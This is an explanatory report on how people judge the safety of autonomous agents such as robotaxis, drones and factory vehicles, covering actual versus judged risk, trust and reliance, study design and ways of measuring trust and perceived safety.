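# Predicting how people judge the safety of autonomous agents

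## Judged safety, actual safety and trust

A safety judgment is a person's estimate of the safety of an autonomous agent or one of its actions. An autonomous agent is a system that works towards a goal for some time, choosing its own actions without step-by-step human control. Examples include a driverless taxi, a drone that plans its own route and a program that carries out office work on a computer. People express safety judgments when they rate an agent on a scale, choose between two plans or take over the controls. Researchers in robotics, transport and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) try to predict these judgments from what the agent does and what the person knows about it.

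In everyday talk about "safe" and "trusted" machines, people conflate four things: the risk an agent poses, the risk people think it poses, how much they trust it, and whether they leave it in charge. Any of these can change while the others stay the same.

### Actual risk and judged risk

Actual risk is the probability of harm or loss, regardless of how people judge it. Analysts compute it with a simulator or count it from outcomes. Decision theorists usually include the size of the harm too. *Navigating uncertainty* (Cooke, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) explains that they define risk as expected loss, the sum of each possible loss weighted by its probability. For a drone that either arrives or doesn't, both definitions rank the options identically. Cooke and colleagues add that the probabilities in real traffic are estimates, so even "actual" risk is uncertain.

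Driverless cars provide an unusually large amount of data on actual safety. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. By the company's own figures, its cars have about 0.01 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers on comparable streets. Waymo concedes that no perfect comparison exists. Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, which makes their record look better than it is and biases the comparison against Waymo. A more serious limit, which Quartz (2026) reported from outside analysts, is that the cars keep to pre-mapped urban roads, so the data are poor evidence about safety on any other kind of road.

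Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) nonetheless reports that 71% of 5,119 American adults surveyed in February 2026 would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in one. Los Angeles allows a closer comparison of judged and actual safety, because Waymo had driven 67 million miles there and its rate of serious-injury crashes rounds to zero. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most of the 1,280 county residents in a University of Southern California poll were still sceptical that services like Waymo's are safe.

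Some of this gap may be a mistake, but someone could also believe Waymo's figures and still decline a ride. Comfort depends on more than the estimated chance of a crash, and people may hold machines to a stricter standard. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) cites experiments in which people required automated driving to be substantially safer than human driving before accepting it. It also cites a finding that most people rate their own driving as above average, so they are not impressed by a car that is "safer than the average driver".

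Experience also seems to matter. Pew Research Center found that 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car were extremely or very comfortable with the idea, compared with 5% of those who had not. The survey can't show how much of this difference is due to experience, because some riders were presumably comfortable before their first ride.

Most people who judge an agent's safety have no crash statistics, so they rely on what they can see, and distance is one of the clearest cues. *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (2026) describes an experiment with a large automated guided vehicle, a driverless carrier used to move loads around factories. The vehicle steered around participants along an aggressive, medium or calm path, in virtual reality and on a real floor, while they pressed a trigger to show how threatened they felt. As the sideways clearance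 grew, they pressed the trigger less and rated the encounter safer. Feeling safer with more clearance is sensible around a heavy machine, but more clearance does not always mean less risk.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is harder to define, because the literature contains two popular definitions. This report uses the one from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable to it. The agent can be a machine or another person. People base this attitude on three kinds of information: what the agent has done (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose).

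Reliance is the person's behaviour, either leaving the agent in charge or taking over. Lee and See connect trust to reliance through a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on, or be even more confident in his own flying.

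The rival definition, from a 1995 paper by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which puts it at the intention stage of the chain. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, reconciles the two definitions by proposing that people weigh trust-as-attitude against perceived risk to arrive at trust-as-intention. On that account, a person can trust a drone equally on two days but send it out only on the day when less is at stake.

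The distinction between trust and dependence seems to matter quite a lot in practice. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in automation and their dependence on it, and found that the correlation between the two across people was on average quite low. A trust questionnaire is therefore a weak predictor of who will take over from the automation.

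Flight tests of a small aeroplane that can fly with or without a pilot suggest one reason. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) describe each crew member as having a level of trust and a threshold, which is the trust needed at that moment. The person takes over when the threshold exceeds their trust. While the aircraft taxied, the test pilot's trust stayed roughly level, but he sometimes took the controls because the software accelerated and braked too gently for his taste, and his impatience raised the threshold. Just after take-off, a sudden nose-down motion lowered trust even when it was objectively safe and stable.

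The scheme is useful, but the evidence for it is weak. Three engineers and two pilots reconstructed their own trust curves from video and flight data. That material included the moments when someone had disengaged the autopilot, so the curves were almost certain to agree with the takeovers.

Calibration is the agreement between a person's trust and the agent's actual performance, or between judged and actual risk. Over-trust is trust beyond what the performance warrants, and under-trust (which Lee and See call "distrust") is trust that falls short of it. Their examples of over-trust include the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to step in after the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. As an example of under-trust, they mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of automation.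 Jonker and Tielman point out that researchers have no single definition of "appropriate" trust, but calibration is a narrower idea that researchers can check.

Lee and See want trust to have resolution and specificity as well as calibration. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes more capable automation from less capable automation, and specificity is whether the trust attaches to a particular function or moment. An overseer who has the same moderate trust in every flight plan may be well calibrated on average over a year but unable to tell which plan to stop.

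### Who judges, and where

An overseer is a person who watches an agent and can approve, correct or stop it, such as the operator at a control station. A commander who decides whether a drone flies is also an overseer, but usually sees less detail and has more responsibility for the result. A passenger could be physically harmed and may have only one button to control the agent. A bystander may have no control over the agent and may not know what it is for.

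These people can disagree about the same behaviour. When the test aircraft taxied gently, the engineers thought it was working as it should, while the pilot could find the same performance unsatisfactory. Cooke and colleagues report that people receiving a parcel by drone and bystanders often differ in how uncertain they feel, largely because they know different things. In *Robots in the City* (2026), some respondents who explained their judgments of street robots worried about malfunctions. One was uneasy about a humanoid robot because its purpose was unclear, and another thought the road was too narrow.

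The commander and the villager under the flight path also stand to lose different things, so any figure for actual risk has to be for a specific harm to a specific victim. A flight might carry an 8% chance of losing the drone and almost no chance of hurting anyone on the ground. The commander is then judging the first risk and the villager the second, so both may be judging well even if their judgments differ.

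Most of the evidence above comes from shared space, where other parties are merely present, as pedestrians are on a street. Some of it may not carry over to contested space, where another party may detect, disrupt or attack the agent. An opponent, unlike a pedestrian, does not share the designers' wish to avoid a collision. Cooke and colleagues recommend that drones in public places make their approach path and next action plain to the people around them. This is good advice over a suburb, but in contested space the same signals would help an opponent shoot the drone down. Actual risk is also harder to establish there, because an analyst who lacks a long record of flights must rely on a simulator and its assumptions about what the opponent will do.

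### The prediction problem

Let *x* be a situation: the agent, what it does, its surroundings and whatever the person's display shows. Let *h* be the person, including their role, their knowledge and sometimes their history with the agent. Together they produce a judgment *j*, which might be a rating, a choice or an intervention. The same person can answer differently on another day, so *j* is really a draw from a distribution, *p*(*j* | *x*, *h*). A judgment model is a function *f* that predicts it:

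ĵ = *f*(*x*, *h*)

Actual risk is a separate quantity, *r* = *R*(*x*), which does not depend on the person until they intervene and change the situation.

The difference between ĵ and *j* is the model's error in predicting the person's judgment, which a researcher measures by asking people. The difference between *j* and *r* is the person's error about the world, and measuring it requires a simulator or a record of outcomes. If people judge safety poorly, a model that predicts their judgments accurately has to reproduce their errors.

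Many studies deal only with judged safety. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) models how perceived risk rises and falls as people watch motorway scenes, and states that the model was not calibrated against objective risk. That is a legitimate choice, but it means that such a model's output should not be used as a measure of actual safety.

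*j* and *r* are hard to compare directly because they are in different units, such as a rating of 5 out of 7 and a loss probability of 0.08. The simplest solution is to compare orderings by checking whether a person judges the riskier of two situations to be safer.

### Two routes past a threat

Here is a case where they might, using invented figures. A drone must cross contested space, and its planning software can send it along either of two routes.

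The near route passes 1 km from a threat, such as an air-defence post. It has one exposed segment, where the threat can reach the drone. A drone has an 8% chance of being lost there, so 92% of drones survive.

The far route never comes closer than 4 km. It has ten exposed segments, each with a 1% chance of loss. A drone has to survive all ten, and if the chance on each segment is the same whatever happened before, the probability of that is

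0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

or about 90.4%. Out of a thousand drones, the near route loses 80 and the far route about 96.

The far route looks safer than the near route but isn't. It stays four times as far from the hazard, and its worst moment is an eighth as dangerous, but it has ten exposed segments. A person can't see their combined risk at a glance and has to work it out by multiplying across the segments. With eight exposed segments, the far route would be safer than the near one, at about 92.3%, but it might look much the same on a map.

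The margin is small and depends on the estimates. If the near segment carried a 10% chance of loss, the order would flip. An overseer would also struggle to learn from experience which route is safer. They would need to count losses over roughly 5,000 flights on each route to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Suppose the software proposes the near route and a human overseer has to approve it. The actual risk is 8%. The overseer judges from the map that the route is dangerous. Trust concerns the planner rather than the route, so an overseer who trusts the planner enough may approve a plan that looks bad to them. Reliance is the act of approving or refusing the plan. If the overseer refuses and orders the far route to protect the drone, its chance of loss rises by about 1.6 percentage points. The overseer would probably have approved the far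 route if the software had proposed it.

In both cases, the overseer approves or intervenes based on what they believe, and neither the 8% nor the 9.6% enters the decision directly. Actual risk affects the outcome of their oversight only to the extent that something on the display, in their training or in their memory has brought their belief into line with it.

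## Choosing the situations that people will judge

A study of safety judgments starts with a set of situations to show people. The researcher needs to know the actual risk in each one to tell whether a participant who calls a flight dangerous is right. The set should also include flights that look safer or more dangerous than they are.

### Varying the cues separately from the risk

Cues visible at a glance, such as closeness, speed and smoothness, often correlate with risk, so an unplanned sample of flights is a poor test of whether people judge by the cues or by the risk itself. If every close pass in the sample is also risky, someone who looks only at distance will give the same answers as someone who estimates the chance of loss, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish them.

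The remedy is to cross the cue with the risk, so that each level of one occurs with each level of the other. Here is a small set of routes that does this, again with invented figures:

| Route | Closest distance to the threat | Exposed segments | Chance of loss on each | Chance of loss overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, lower risk | 1 km | 1 | 4% | 4.0% |
| Near, higher risk | 1 km | 3 | 4% | 11.5% |
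| Far, lower risk | 4 km | 4 | 1% | 3.9% |
| Far, higher risk | 4 km | 12 | 1% | 11.4% |

A participant who judges by distance will rate both near routes as more dangerous than both far ones. A participant who counts exposed segments will rate the lower-risk far route, which has four, as more dangerous than the higher-risk near route, which has three. Only a participant who judges overall risk will give the two 4% routes similar ratings, and likewise the two 11% routes. If the researcher had used only the higher-risk near route and the lower-risk far one, participants judging by distance and participants judging by risk would have given the same answer.

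Speed needs the same treatment, because flying faster can either lower or raise the risk. Suppose a threat has a 0.2% chance of hitting a drone in each second that the drone is within range. A drone that takes 40 seconds to cross that range has a 7.7% chance of being hit, and one that flies twice as fast has a 3.9% chance. Over a crowded street, however, more speed usually means a harder impact and less time to avoid it.

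Some combinations are hard to stage. A close pass with little risk needs an explanation, such as a hill between the drone and the threat. If the display doesn't show the hill, the experiment tests the display more than the person's judgment.

In *The Role of Drone Appearance and Capability in Human Trust*, Rezaei Khavas, Majdi and colleagues compared trust in two real drones that differed in several cues at once. The Elios 2 has a protective cage, a high-tech look and a shrill noise, while the Mavic Air 2 is quieter and has no cage. The researchers expected the Elios's looks to raise trust and its noise to lower it. Among people who watched a single drone in a bright corridor, the average trust scores were nearly equal, at 52.8 for the Elios and 53.4 for the Mavic. The two effects may have cancelled out, or neither may exist. The researchers acknowledge that they would have to study each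 factor separately to find out.

Researchers can also vary what people hear about an agent separately from what the agent does. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), the experimenters randomly assigned people to a video about the dangers of automated cars, a video about their benefits, or no information about risk. Every participant then experienced the car both with and without system errors, so the analysis can separate the effect of the videos from the effect of the errors.

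A model also needs a broad set of situations to learn from. Four drone routes are enough to show which cue someone is using, but not to predict how they would judge a fifth route in different terrain. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* used 105 scripted events from four kinds of motorway encounter, such as a car ahead braking hard, and varied the intensity of the manoeuvre within each kind. Between 200 and 300 people rated each event.

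### Computing actual risk

Researchers can most easily know an agent's performance by setting it themselves. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) draws on an experiment in which participants steered four simulated drones while also checking the drones' images for threats. The experimenters fixed the reliability of the drones' threat detection at 70%, 80% or 90%, so they knew how much trust the detection deserved. The risk also depends on which errors the detector makes. A detector that is wrong a fifth of the time might raise false alarms or miss threats, and a missed threat will usually do more harm.

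When the risk depends on a planner, the terrain and an opponent together, the analyst has to simulate the situation many times and count the losses. If the true chance of loss is *p* and the analyst makes *n* independent runs, the standard error of the estimate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a route with an 8% chance of loss, 1,000 runs give a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points and 10,000 runs give about 0.3. Only the larger number is enough to reliably distinguish an 8% route from a 9.6% one. The runs should leave out human intervention, since otherwise the measured loss rate depends on the person as well as the plan.

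More runs won't correct a wrong assumption. If the simulated radar detects less than the real one, every run contains the same mistake. An analyst can guard against this by repeating the count under several assumptions about the opponent and keeping only the pairs of routes whose order stays the same.

Experts can also label flights by eye. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, did this with simulated flights of PX4, a widely used open-source drone autopilot. Their software placed boxes in the drone's way and kept changing the layout to make the flight harder. Three of the researchers then independently labelled each flight safe or unsafe, and the majority decided. They counted a flight as unsafe if the drone came within 1 m of an obstacle, or if it came within 1 to 3 m on a path that suggested a high risk of collision.

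The validators disagreed on 10.5% of the 189 flights in one set and 6.5% of the 542 flights in another, mostly on borderline cases. Under a simpler rule from earlier work, any flight that passes within 1.5 m of an obstacle is unsafe. The validators' final labels differed from this rule for 9% of the first set and 12% of the second, mainly because they accepted some flights that came that close. They labeled 25 flights unsafe in the first set and 138 in the second, compared with 42 and 199 under the rule.

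Neither the rule nor the labels should stand in for actual risk. The rule's 1.5 m threshold is a safety margin based on the size of the drone. The labels are safety judgments that three drone researchers made while looking at plots that highlighted the drone's smallest distance from an obstacle.

The same flights could supply a measure closer to actual risk. The researchers ran each obstacle layout nine or ten times, so an analyst could count the crashes for each one. But nine runs are very few, so even if a drone completes all of them without crashing, its crash probability on that layout could still be as high as 28% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

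Khatiri and colleagues also labelled each flight as "certain" if the drone moved smoothly and consistently, or "uncertain" if it moved erratically. Erratic flights were usually unsafe, so someone who judged safety only by smoothness would have agreed with the validators on 87% of flights in the first set and 89% in the second. A random sample of these flights would therefore provide little evidence about whether people attend to smoothness or to danger.

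The useful flights for that purpose are the 83 exceptions out of 731. In 59 of them the drone wobbled but stayed safe, and in 24 it flew smoothly into an unsafe position. A researcher could take 24 flights of each of the four types and get a balanced set of 96. However, the same people gave both labels from the same plots, so a wobbly path may have made them more inclined to call a flight unsafe.

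### Simulator, video or live flight

Live drone flights look and sound realistic, but Rezaei Khavas and colleagues point out that even a drone programmed to follow a set path varies in its take-off, speed, altitude and route. Each participant in a live trial therefore judges a slightly different flight, and the researcher may mistake differences between flights for differences between people. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues avoided this problem by filming the drones and showing the recordings to 180 people online. A researcher who needs live flights can at least log the track of each one and treat it as the situation that the participant judged.

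Simulated flights vary too. Khatiri and colleagues found that a drone facing the same obstacles could take different routes around them, and that the same test could pass on one run and fail on another. A recording lets everyone see the same flight, but it shows only one way the plan could have turned out, so a dangerous plan can look safe if the recorded flight happened to go well. The question has to make clear whether participants are judging the plan or the flight they watched.

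Researchers also can't ethically expose volunteers to serious danger in live trials, so the actual risk has to stay close to zero however threatening the machine looks. *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* tested virtual reality as a substitute. The ten participants, all workers at a forklift manufacturer, rated the virtual encounters 0.7 points less safe than the real ones on a five-point scale. Three of them felt less safe in the headset even though they knew that nothing could hit them. Calmer paths got better ratings in both settings, so virtual reality may preserve how situations rank better than it preserves the ratings themselves, but ten people are too few to confirm this.

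Video is cheap and repeatable, but people's judgments can depend on where the clip ends. In *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025), people watched recordings of minor accidents involving automated cars. Their average risk rating was 4.01 when the clip stopped 0.4 seconds before the accident and 4.61 when it showed the accident. An overseer has to decide before the outcome, so a clip used to predict the overseer's judgment should also stop before the outcome.

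Simulated video would spare researchers the cost of crashing real drones. Rezaei Khavas, Meriaux and colleagues (2023), in *Validating Drone Trust Testing in Navigation Deviation Cases in Simulation*, proposed testing whether it can replace real video. They planned to film two drones, each keeping to its path, straying by less than 0.25 m, straying further and hitting a wall, and then to recreate every flight in a simulator, for 16 videos in all. They warn that the trust ratings will be useless unless the simulated drone falls to the ground convincingly.

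They plan to accept the simulation if its ratings don't differ significantly from those of the real videos, but a study with too few participants would also find no significant difference. It would be better to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then test whether the actual difference is smaller.

Researchers also have to choose whether to show people one agent at a time or two together. The *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (2023) describes a trust test for small drones that allows either. In the experiment with the Elios and the Mavic, the Elios had the advantage of its own lights in a dark corridor. It scored 3.4 points higher on trust than the Mavic when each person saw one drone, and 13.6 points higher when each person saw both. (Some of the paper's test statistics don't fit its *p*-values, but the averages and spreads support the larger gap.) Showing both drones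 makes a study more sensitive, but it may also draw people's attention to differences that an overseer who sees only one plan would never notice.

### The participant's role and display

A participant also needs a role, because the role determines whose safety is at stake and how much attention the participant can give the agent. In *Trust in machines*, Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025) had each participant fly a simulated crewed aircraft through contested space with the help of four drones. The team had to visit a series of detection points while radar covered the danger zones. If a drone stayed in a zone too long, it counted as exposed and the mission failed.

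Participants could send the drones to a point, but a neural network steered them. The network had learned to estimate the long-run reward of each of three possible manoeuvres. Those estimates are not probabilities of detection, so to measure the actual risk, a researcher would have to run the planner through many missions and count the exposures.

Eighty people flew the mission with a keyboard and monitor, and 87 others used a virtual-reality headset. Everyone answered one question about their trust in the drones after a training flight and again after the mission. In the monitor group, extraversion explained about 10% of the variation in initial trust. Initial trust and emotional stability together explained about 22% of the variation in later trust. Initial trust also predicted later trust in the headset group.

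These results suggest that a judgment model should include information about the person judging. They don't show whether trust changed with risk, because the experiment had no condition in which the drones flew more dangerously. They also don't isolate the effect of the headset, because undergraduates made up 80% of the monitor group and 28% of the headset group, and the headset display included a safety status and a count of radar entries where the monitor showed other data.

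Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues at Georgia Tech varied the agent's behaviour in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*. They asked 28 people to act as intelligence analysts aboard a simulated aircraft and pick out armed ships among fishing and cargo vessels. Each armed ship had a weapons zone, drawn as a ring on the display, and the aircraft took damage inside it. One autopilot flew a fixed search pattern and left the analyst to steer around the zones, while the other avoided them by itself.

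The avoiding autopilot calculated a safety margin for every ship:

margin = (distance to the ship)² − (radius of its zone)²

The margin is positive outside the zone and negative inside. At each moment, the software chose the command closest to its intended course that would keep every margin from falling below zero. When zones overlapped or ships closed in, sometimes no command could do this.

Crews took almost no damage under either autopilot when there were few ships. When there were many, crews took more damage under the fixed pattern, while the avoiding autopilot kept damage low but took longer to finish the mission. In a few missions, however, the avoiding autopilot found no safe command and continued into a weapons zone without warning. Analysts who failed to take over suffered the damage and said afterwards that they trusted the autopilot less. An agent like this is a valuable test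 case for safety judgments because it performs well on average but has rare failures that are hard to predict.

*Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, the companion paper by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, describes the full design. Each of the 27 people in the analysis flew eight missions in a balanced order, one for each combination of four autopilot behaviours and two levels of workload. The heavier workload had 20 ships instead of 10, speeds of 15 knots instead of 5 and a more complex search pattern, so any of these changes could have caused the extra damage.

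The most striking result has a similar problem. Under heavy workload, 70.3% of participants passed a question about what was happening around the aircraft when they flew with the fixed pattern, but only 44.4% passed with the avoiding autopilot. People may have relied on the autopilot and paid less attention, but they may also have faced a harder question. The researchers' examples suggest that participants had to say how many red targets had appeared with the fixed pattern, but had to name the emptiest quarter of the search area with the avoiding autopilot.

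The damage score is a clear measure of harm, but it reflects the performance of the crew as a whole, because the analyst could redirect the aircraft. The display also marked the edge of the danger with a ring, so closeness to the ring and actual risk were correlated. A researcher could find out which of the two people respond to by keeping the rings the same size and varying how dangerous each ship is inside its ring, as long as people can learn about these differences from the display or the briefing.

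Most of these participants were novices. Of the 27 in the Georgia Tech analysis, 22 had no flight experience and one held a pilot's licence. Novices suited the researchers, who were interested in aircraft that carry crews without pilot training. They are less suitable for predicting how an experienced drone operator will judge a route, since the operator may know how terrain blocks radar and give less weight to distance. Trained operators are scarce, so a practical compromise is to build the model on many novices' judgments and then check whether a smaller trained group ranks the same situations in the same order.

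## Measuring the judgment

Once the situations are ready, the researcher has to record each person's judgment in a form that a model can predict. The main options are a questionnaire, a single rating, the person's behaviour and signals from the body.

| Measure | Example with a drone | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | After a mission, the operator rates 12 statements about the drone | To compare attitudes to different agents, if the answers can wait until the task ends |
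| Single rating | The operator rates the danger of each route from 1 to 7 | To give a model a judgment of every situation |
| Behaviour | The operator lets a flight continue or aborts it | To predict what overseers will do |
| Bodily signal | Electrodes record how much the operator sweats during the flight | To follow someone without interrupting them, alongside another measure |

The choice of measure matters because measures can give conflicting results. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 30 measures and concluded that people's answers about trust don't consistently match their behaviour. It also found that researchers most often used their own questions, which makes results hard to compare between studies.

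### Trust questionnaires

The most popular published questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury introduced in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and the other seven include "The system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system". Researchers usually reverse the five distrust scores and average all 12.

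That average treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski and Brühlmann, 2024) tested this assumption with 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rated them. The answers suggested two factors (groups of items that people tend to answer alike), trust and distrust, and did not fit a single one. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) found the same two factors but could not rule out that the second only reflects how people respond to negative statements, because the distrust items are also the negatively worded ones. Until someone settles this, it is safer to report separate trust and distrust scores as well as the average.

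McGrath and colleagues also tested whether the scale responds to an agent's performance. They asked 270 people to read about a good or bad performance by a self-driving car, an assistant that recommends phone plans, or a medical app. Average trust in the car was 4.55 when it performed well and 2.95 when it performed badly. For each of the three applications, a statistical model that included the trust score explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use the application.

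This high figure probably overstates how well the scale predicts reliance. Participants only read a story, and they reported their trust and their intentions in the same survey. Patton and Wickens found a much weaker relationship when they reviewed studies that measured what people did.

Twelve items are too many to repeat during a task, so McGrath and colleagues cut the scale to three, on which people rate their confidence in the agent, its reliability and how far they can trust it. The short form distinguished good performance from bad at least as clearly as the full scale, with a difference of 2.1 standard deviations against 1.6. However, it omits every distrust item, including the only statement about harm: "The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome". Researchers who want to measure safety judgments should therefore add a question about harm.

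A short questionnaire can measure both trust and distrust. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* describes a four-item version with two items for each. Scores on this version correlated moderately with how much people actually relied on the advice, which is a more demanding test than correlation with what they said they intended to do.

Participants can misread even the word "system". In a pilot test for *Humans vs. Robots*, some participants who watched a video of a hand thought "the system" meant the stage around it, so the researchers replaced the word with "arm". A drone operator could take "the system" to mean the aircraft, the route planner or the whole control station, and might trust each differently.

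*Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes a questionnaire that divides trust more finely. Its current version has five dimensions with four items each, all listed in *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024). Performance trust covers whether the agent is reliable (with items such as "predictable" and "consistent") and competent ("skilled", "capable"). Moral trust covers whether it is ethical ("principled"), transparent ("sincere") and benevolent ("considerate"). Kohn and colleagues note that participants can skip items that don't apply, which is useful when they are rating a drone and an item such as "sincere" doesn't fit.

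Some evidence suggests that people judge performance and morality separately. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) reports that people gave a robot adviser a lower average score for moral trust than a human adviser (3.66 against 4.55), but showed no overall difference in how capable they thought the two were. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), moral trust fell after a robot violated people's trust, while the change in performance trust was not statistically significant. That study had only 14 usable participants, and the *p*-value for the change in performance trust was 0.07, so it is weak evidence that performance trust stayed the same.

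*Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) raises the more basic objection that the questionnaire may not work reliably when people deal with an actual robot, because its developers chose and grouped the items by asking people online to sort words about trust.

Scores from before and after a mission may not be comparable either. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) needed 14 items in two dimensions to measure people's initial trust in a product, but 11 items in three dimensions after they had used it. If experience changes what people mean by trust, a rise in the average score is hard to interpret.

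The Godspeed questionnaire, which Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009 for rating robots, includes a section on perceived safety. People rate their emotional state on three five-point scales: anxious to relaxed, agitated to calm, and quiescent to surprised. The last scale runs in the opposite direction, so the researcher has to reverse it. These items suit a bystander or a factory worker standing next to the machine better than a remote operator, who may be relaxed while sending a drone on a route that will probably destroy it. Surprise is also a doubtful sign of danger, since a robot can surprise people by being gentle.

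### Single ratings during the task

A model that learns from a hundred routes needs a judgment of each one, so asking a single question per route is more practical than giving a full questionnaire. Kohn and colleagues recommend taking the question from a well-tested scale rather than writing a new one. They report that one item from such a scale can often predict outcomes as well as the whole scale, although researchers disagree about this. An early example of a single question comes from Lee and Moray's work on factory automation: "How much did you trust the automatic controller of the steam pump?" They paired it with a question about self-confidence, because operators tend to rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves.

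Participants can answer even faster if they only report whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same since they last answered. The researcher then knows the direction of each change but not the level, and has to sample often to track trust over time.

For safety judgments, it may be better to ask about risk directly, with a question such as "Out of 100 flights like this one, how many would end with the loss of the drone?" The answer is in the same units as the simulator's estimate, so the researcher can subtract one from the other. People are often bad at giving probabilities and tend to choose round numbers, so their ranking of the routes may be more reliable than the numbers they give.

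A safety rating doesn't show what the person was thinking about. In *Towards Affective Drone Swarms* (Nguyen, Grispino and Lyons, 2018), 24 people watched two clips online of a pair of palm-sized drones flying a figure of eight, once with smooth curves and once with square corners. They rated how safe they would feel from 0 to 4, and the average was about 2.2 for both clips. Their written reasons mostly concerned the drones' size, whether someone seemed to be in control, and whether the drones were just toys. One person called them toys "with blades on them" and gave a 1. Sharp corners may matter more on a larger drone, or the study may have been too small to detect their effect.

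Asking several single questions together can show which impressions go with trust. Navarro, Patrikar and colleagues (2023), in *Learned Tree Search for Long-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Shared Airspace*, asked 26 certified pilots to land a simulated aircraft while a second aircraft approached the same runway. Each pilot did this three times, with a human, the researchers' new planning algorithm and a simpler algorithm flying the other aircraft in turn. After each landing, the pilot rated the other aircraft's flying on five-point scales. The ratings correlated with trust as follows:

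| Rating of the other aircraft | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Comfort | 0.92 |
| Smoothness | 0.81 |
| Predictability | 0.77 |
| Following aviation guidelines | 0.76 |
| Flying skill | 0.71 |
| Cooperation | 0.65 |
| Collision risk | −0.56 |
| Abruptness | −0.56 |

The experiment can't show that pilots care more about comfort than about collisions, because ratings of danger are unlikely to correlate strongly with anything if the danger itself hardly varies. Navarro and colleagues explain that they did not design the experiment to include adversarial behaviour. The human and the new algorithm generally stayed at least 0.5 km away from the participant. The simpler algorithm came closer more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

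The pilots also gave all these ratings together, straight after landing, so a general liking for the other pilot would have pushed up every correlation. Comfort and trust correlated at 0.92, so the pilots may have treated them as almost the same question.

Trust had a surprisingly low correlation (0.26) with whether the pilots thought a human was flying. The pilots were also not good at telling, as only 12 of the 26 recognised the human as human, while 18 thought the new algorithm was human.

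### Bodily signals

Skin conductance rises when people sweat, and they sweat more when they are emotionally aroused. It can be measured continuously without interrupting the task, although electrodes on the hand can get in the way of the controls. But excitement, stress and mental effort all raise skin conductance. An operator may sweat because the drone is in danger or because three messages have arrived at once.

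A change in heart rate variability could reflect a change in either workload or trust. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* used sensors worn by certified pilots to record their heart rate variability, pupil size, muscle activity and voice intensity, and estimated workload and attention from these signals. Other researchers have used heart rate variability to estimate trust, on the theory that a trusted partner makes the work less stressful. An experiment that uses it to study trust therefore has to hold workload steady.

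Kohn and colleagues advise against using skin conductance or heart rate variability as the main measure of trust, and doubt that either will ever correlate more than moderately with trust. They are more positive about eye tracking, because people tend to look less often at automation that they trust. Eye tracking works best when the automation has its own area of the screen. Otherwise the researcher can't tell whether the operator is checking the automation or doing the rest of the job.

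Measuring brain activity might reveal a person's reaction before they have decided what to do. For instance, electrodes on the scalp can pick up signs of surprise when automation makes a mistake. But surprise is not the same as a judgment of danger, and the equipment and analysis take specialist skill. Kohn and colleagues recommend brain measures mainly for researchers who study how trust works, and suggest avoiding them in routine experiments.

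### Behaviour

For human oversight, the most relevant judgment is whether the person intervenes. Researchers can also record whether someone delegates a task to the agent, follows its advice or double-checks its work. When a robot approaches a person directly, researchers can measure stopping distance, which is how near the person lets the robot come before halting it. It is measured in metres and easy to model, but it only applies to someone close to the robot.

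Actions have causes other than trust and judged risk. Kohn and colleagues point out that busy operators may leave automation in charge because they have no time to do anything else, and that underworked operators may check on it because they are bored. People also dislike switching between manual and automatic control, so someone may be worried for a while before taking over. Researchers usually address these problems by controlling the workload and also collecting a rating.

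Reaction times are especially hard to interpret. Some researchers take a slow response to an alarm as a sign of high trust, because the operator had stopped paying attention. Others take a slow decision about the automation's advice as a sign of low trust, because the operator was thinking it over.

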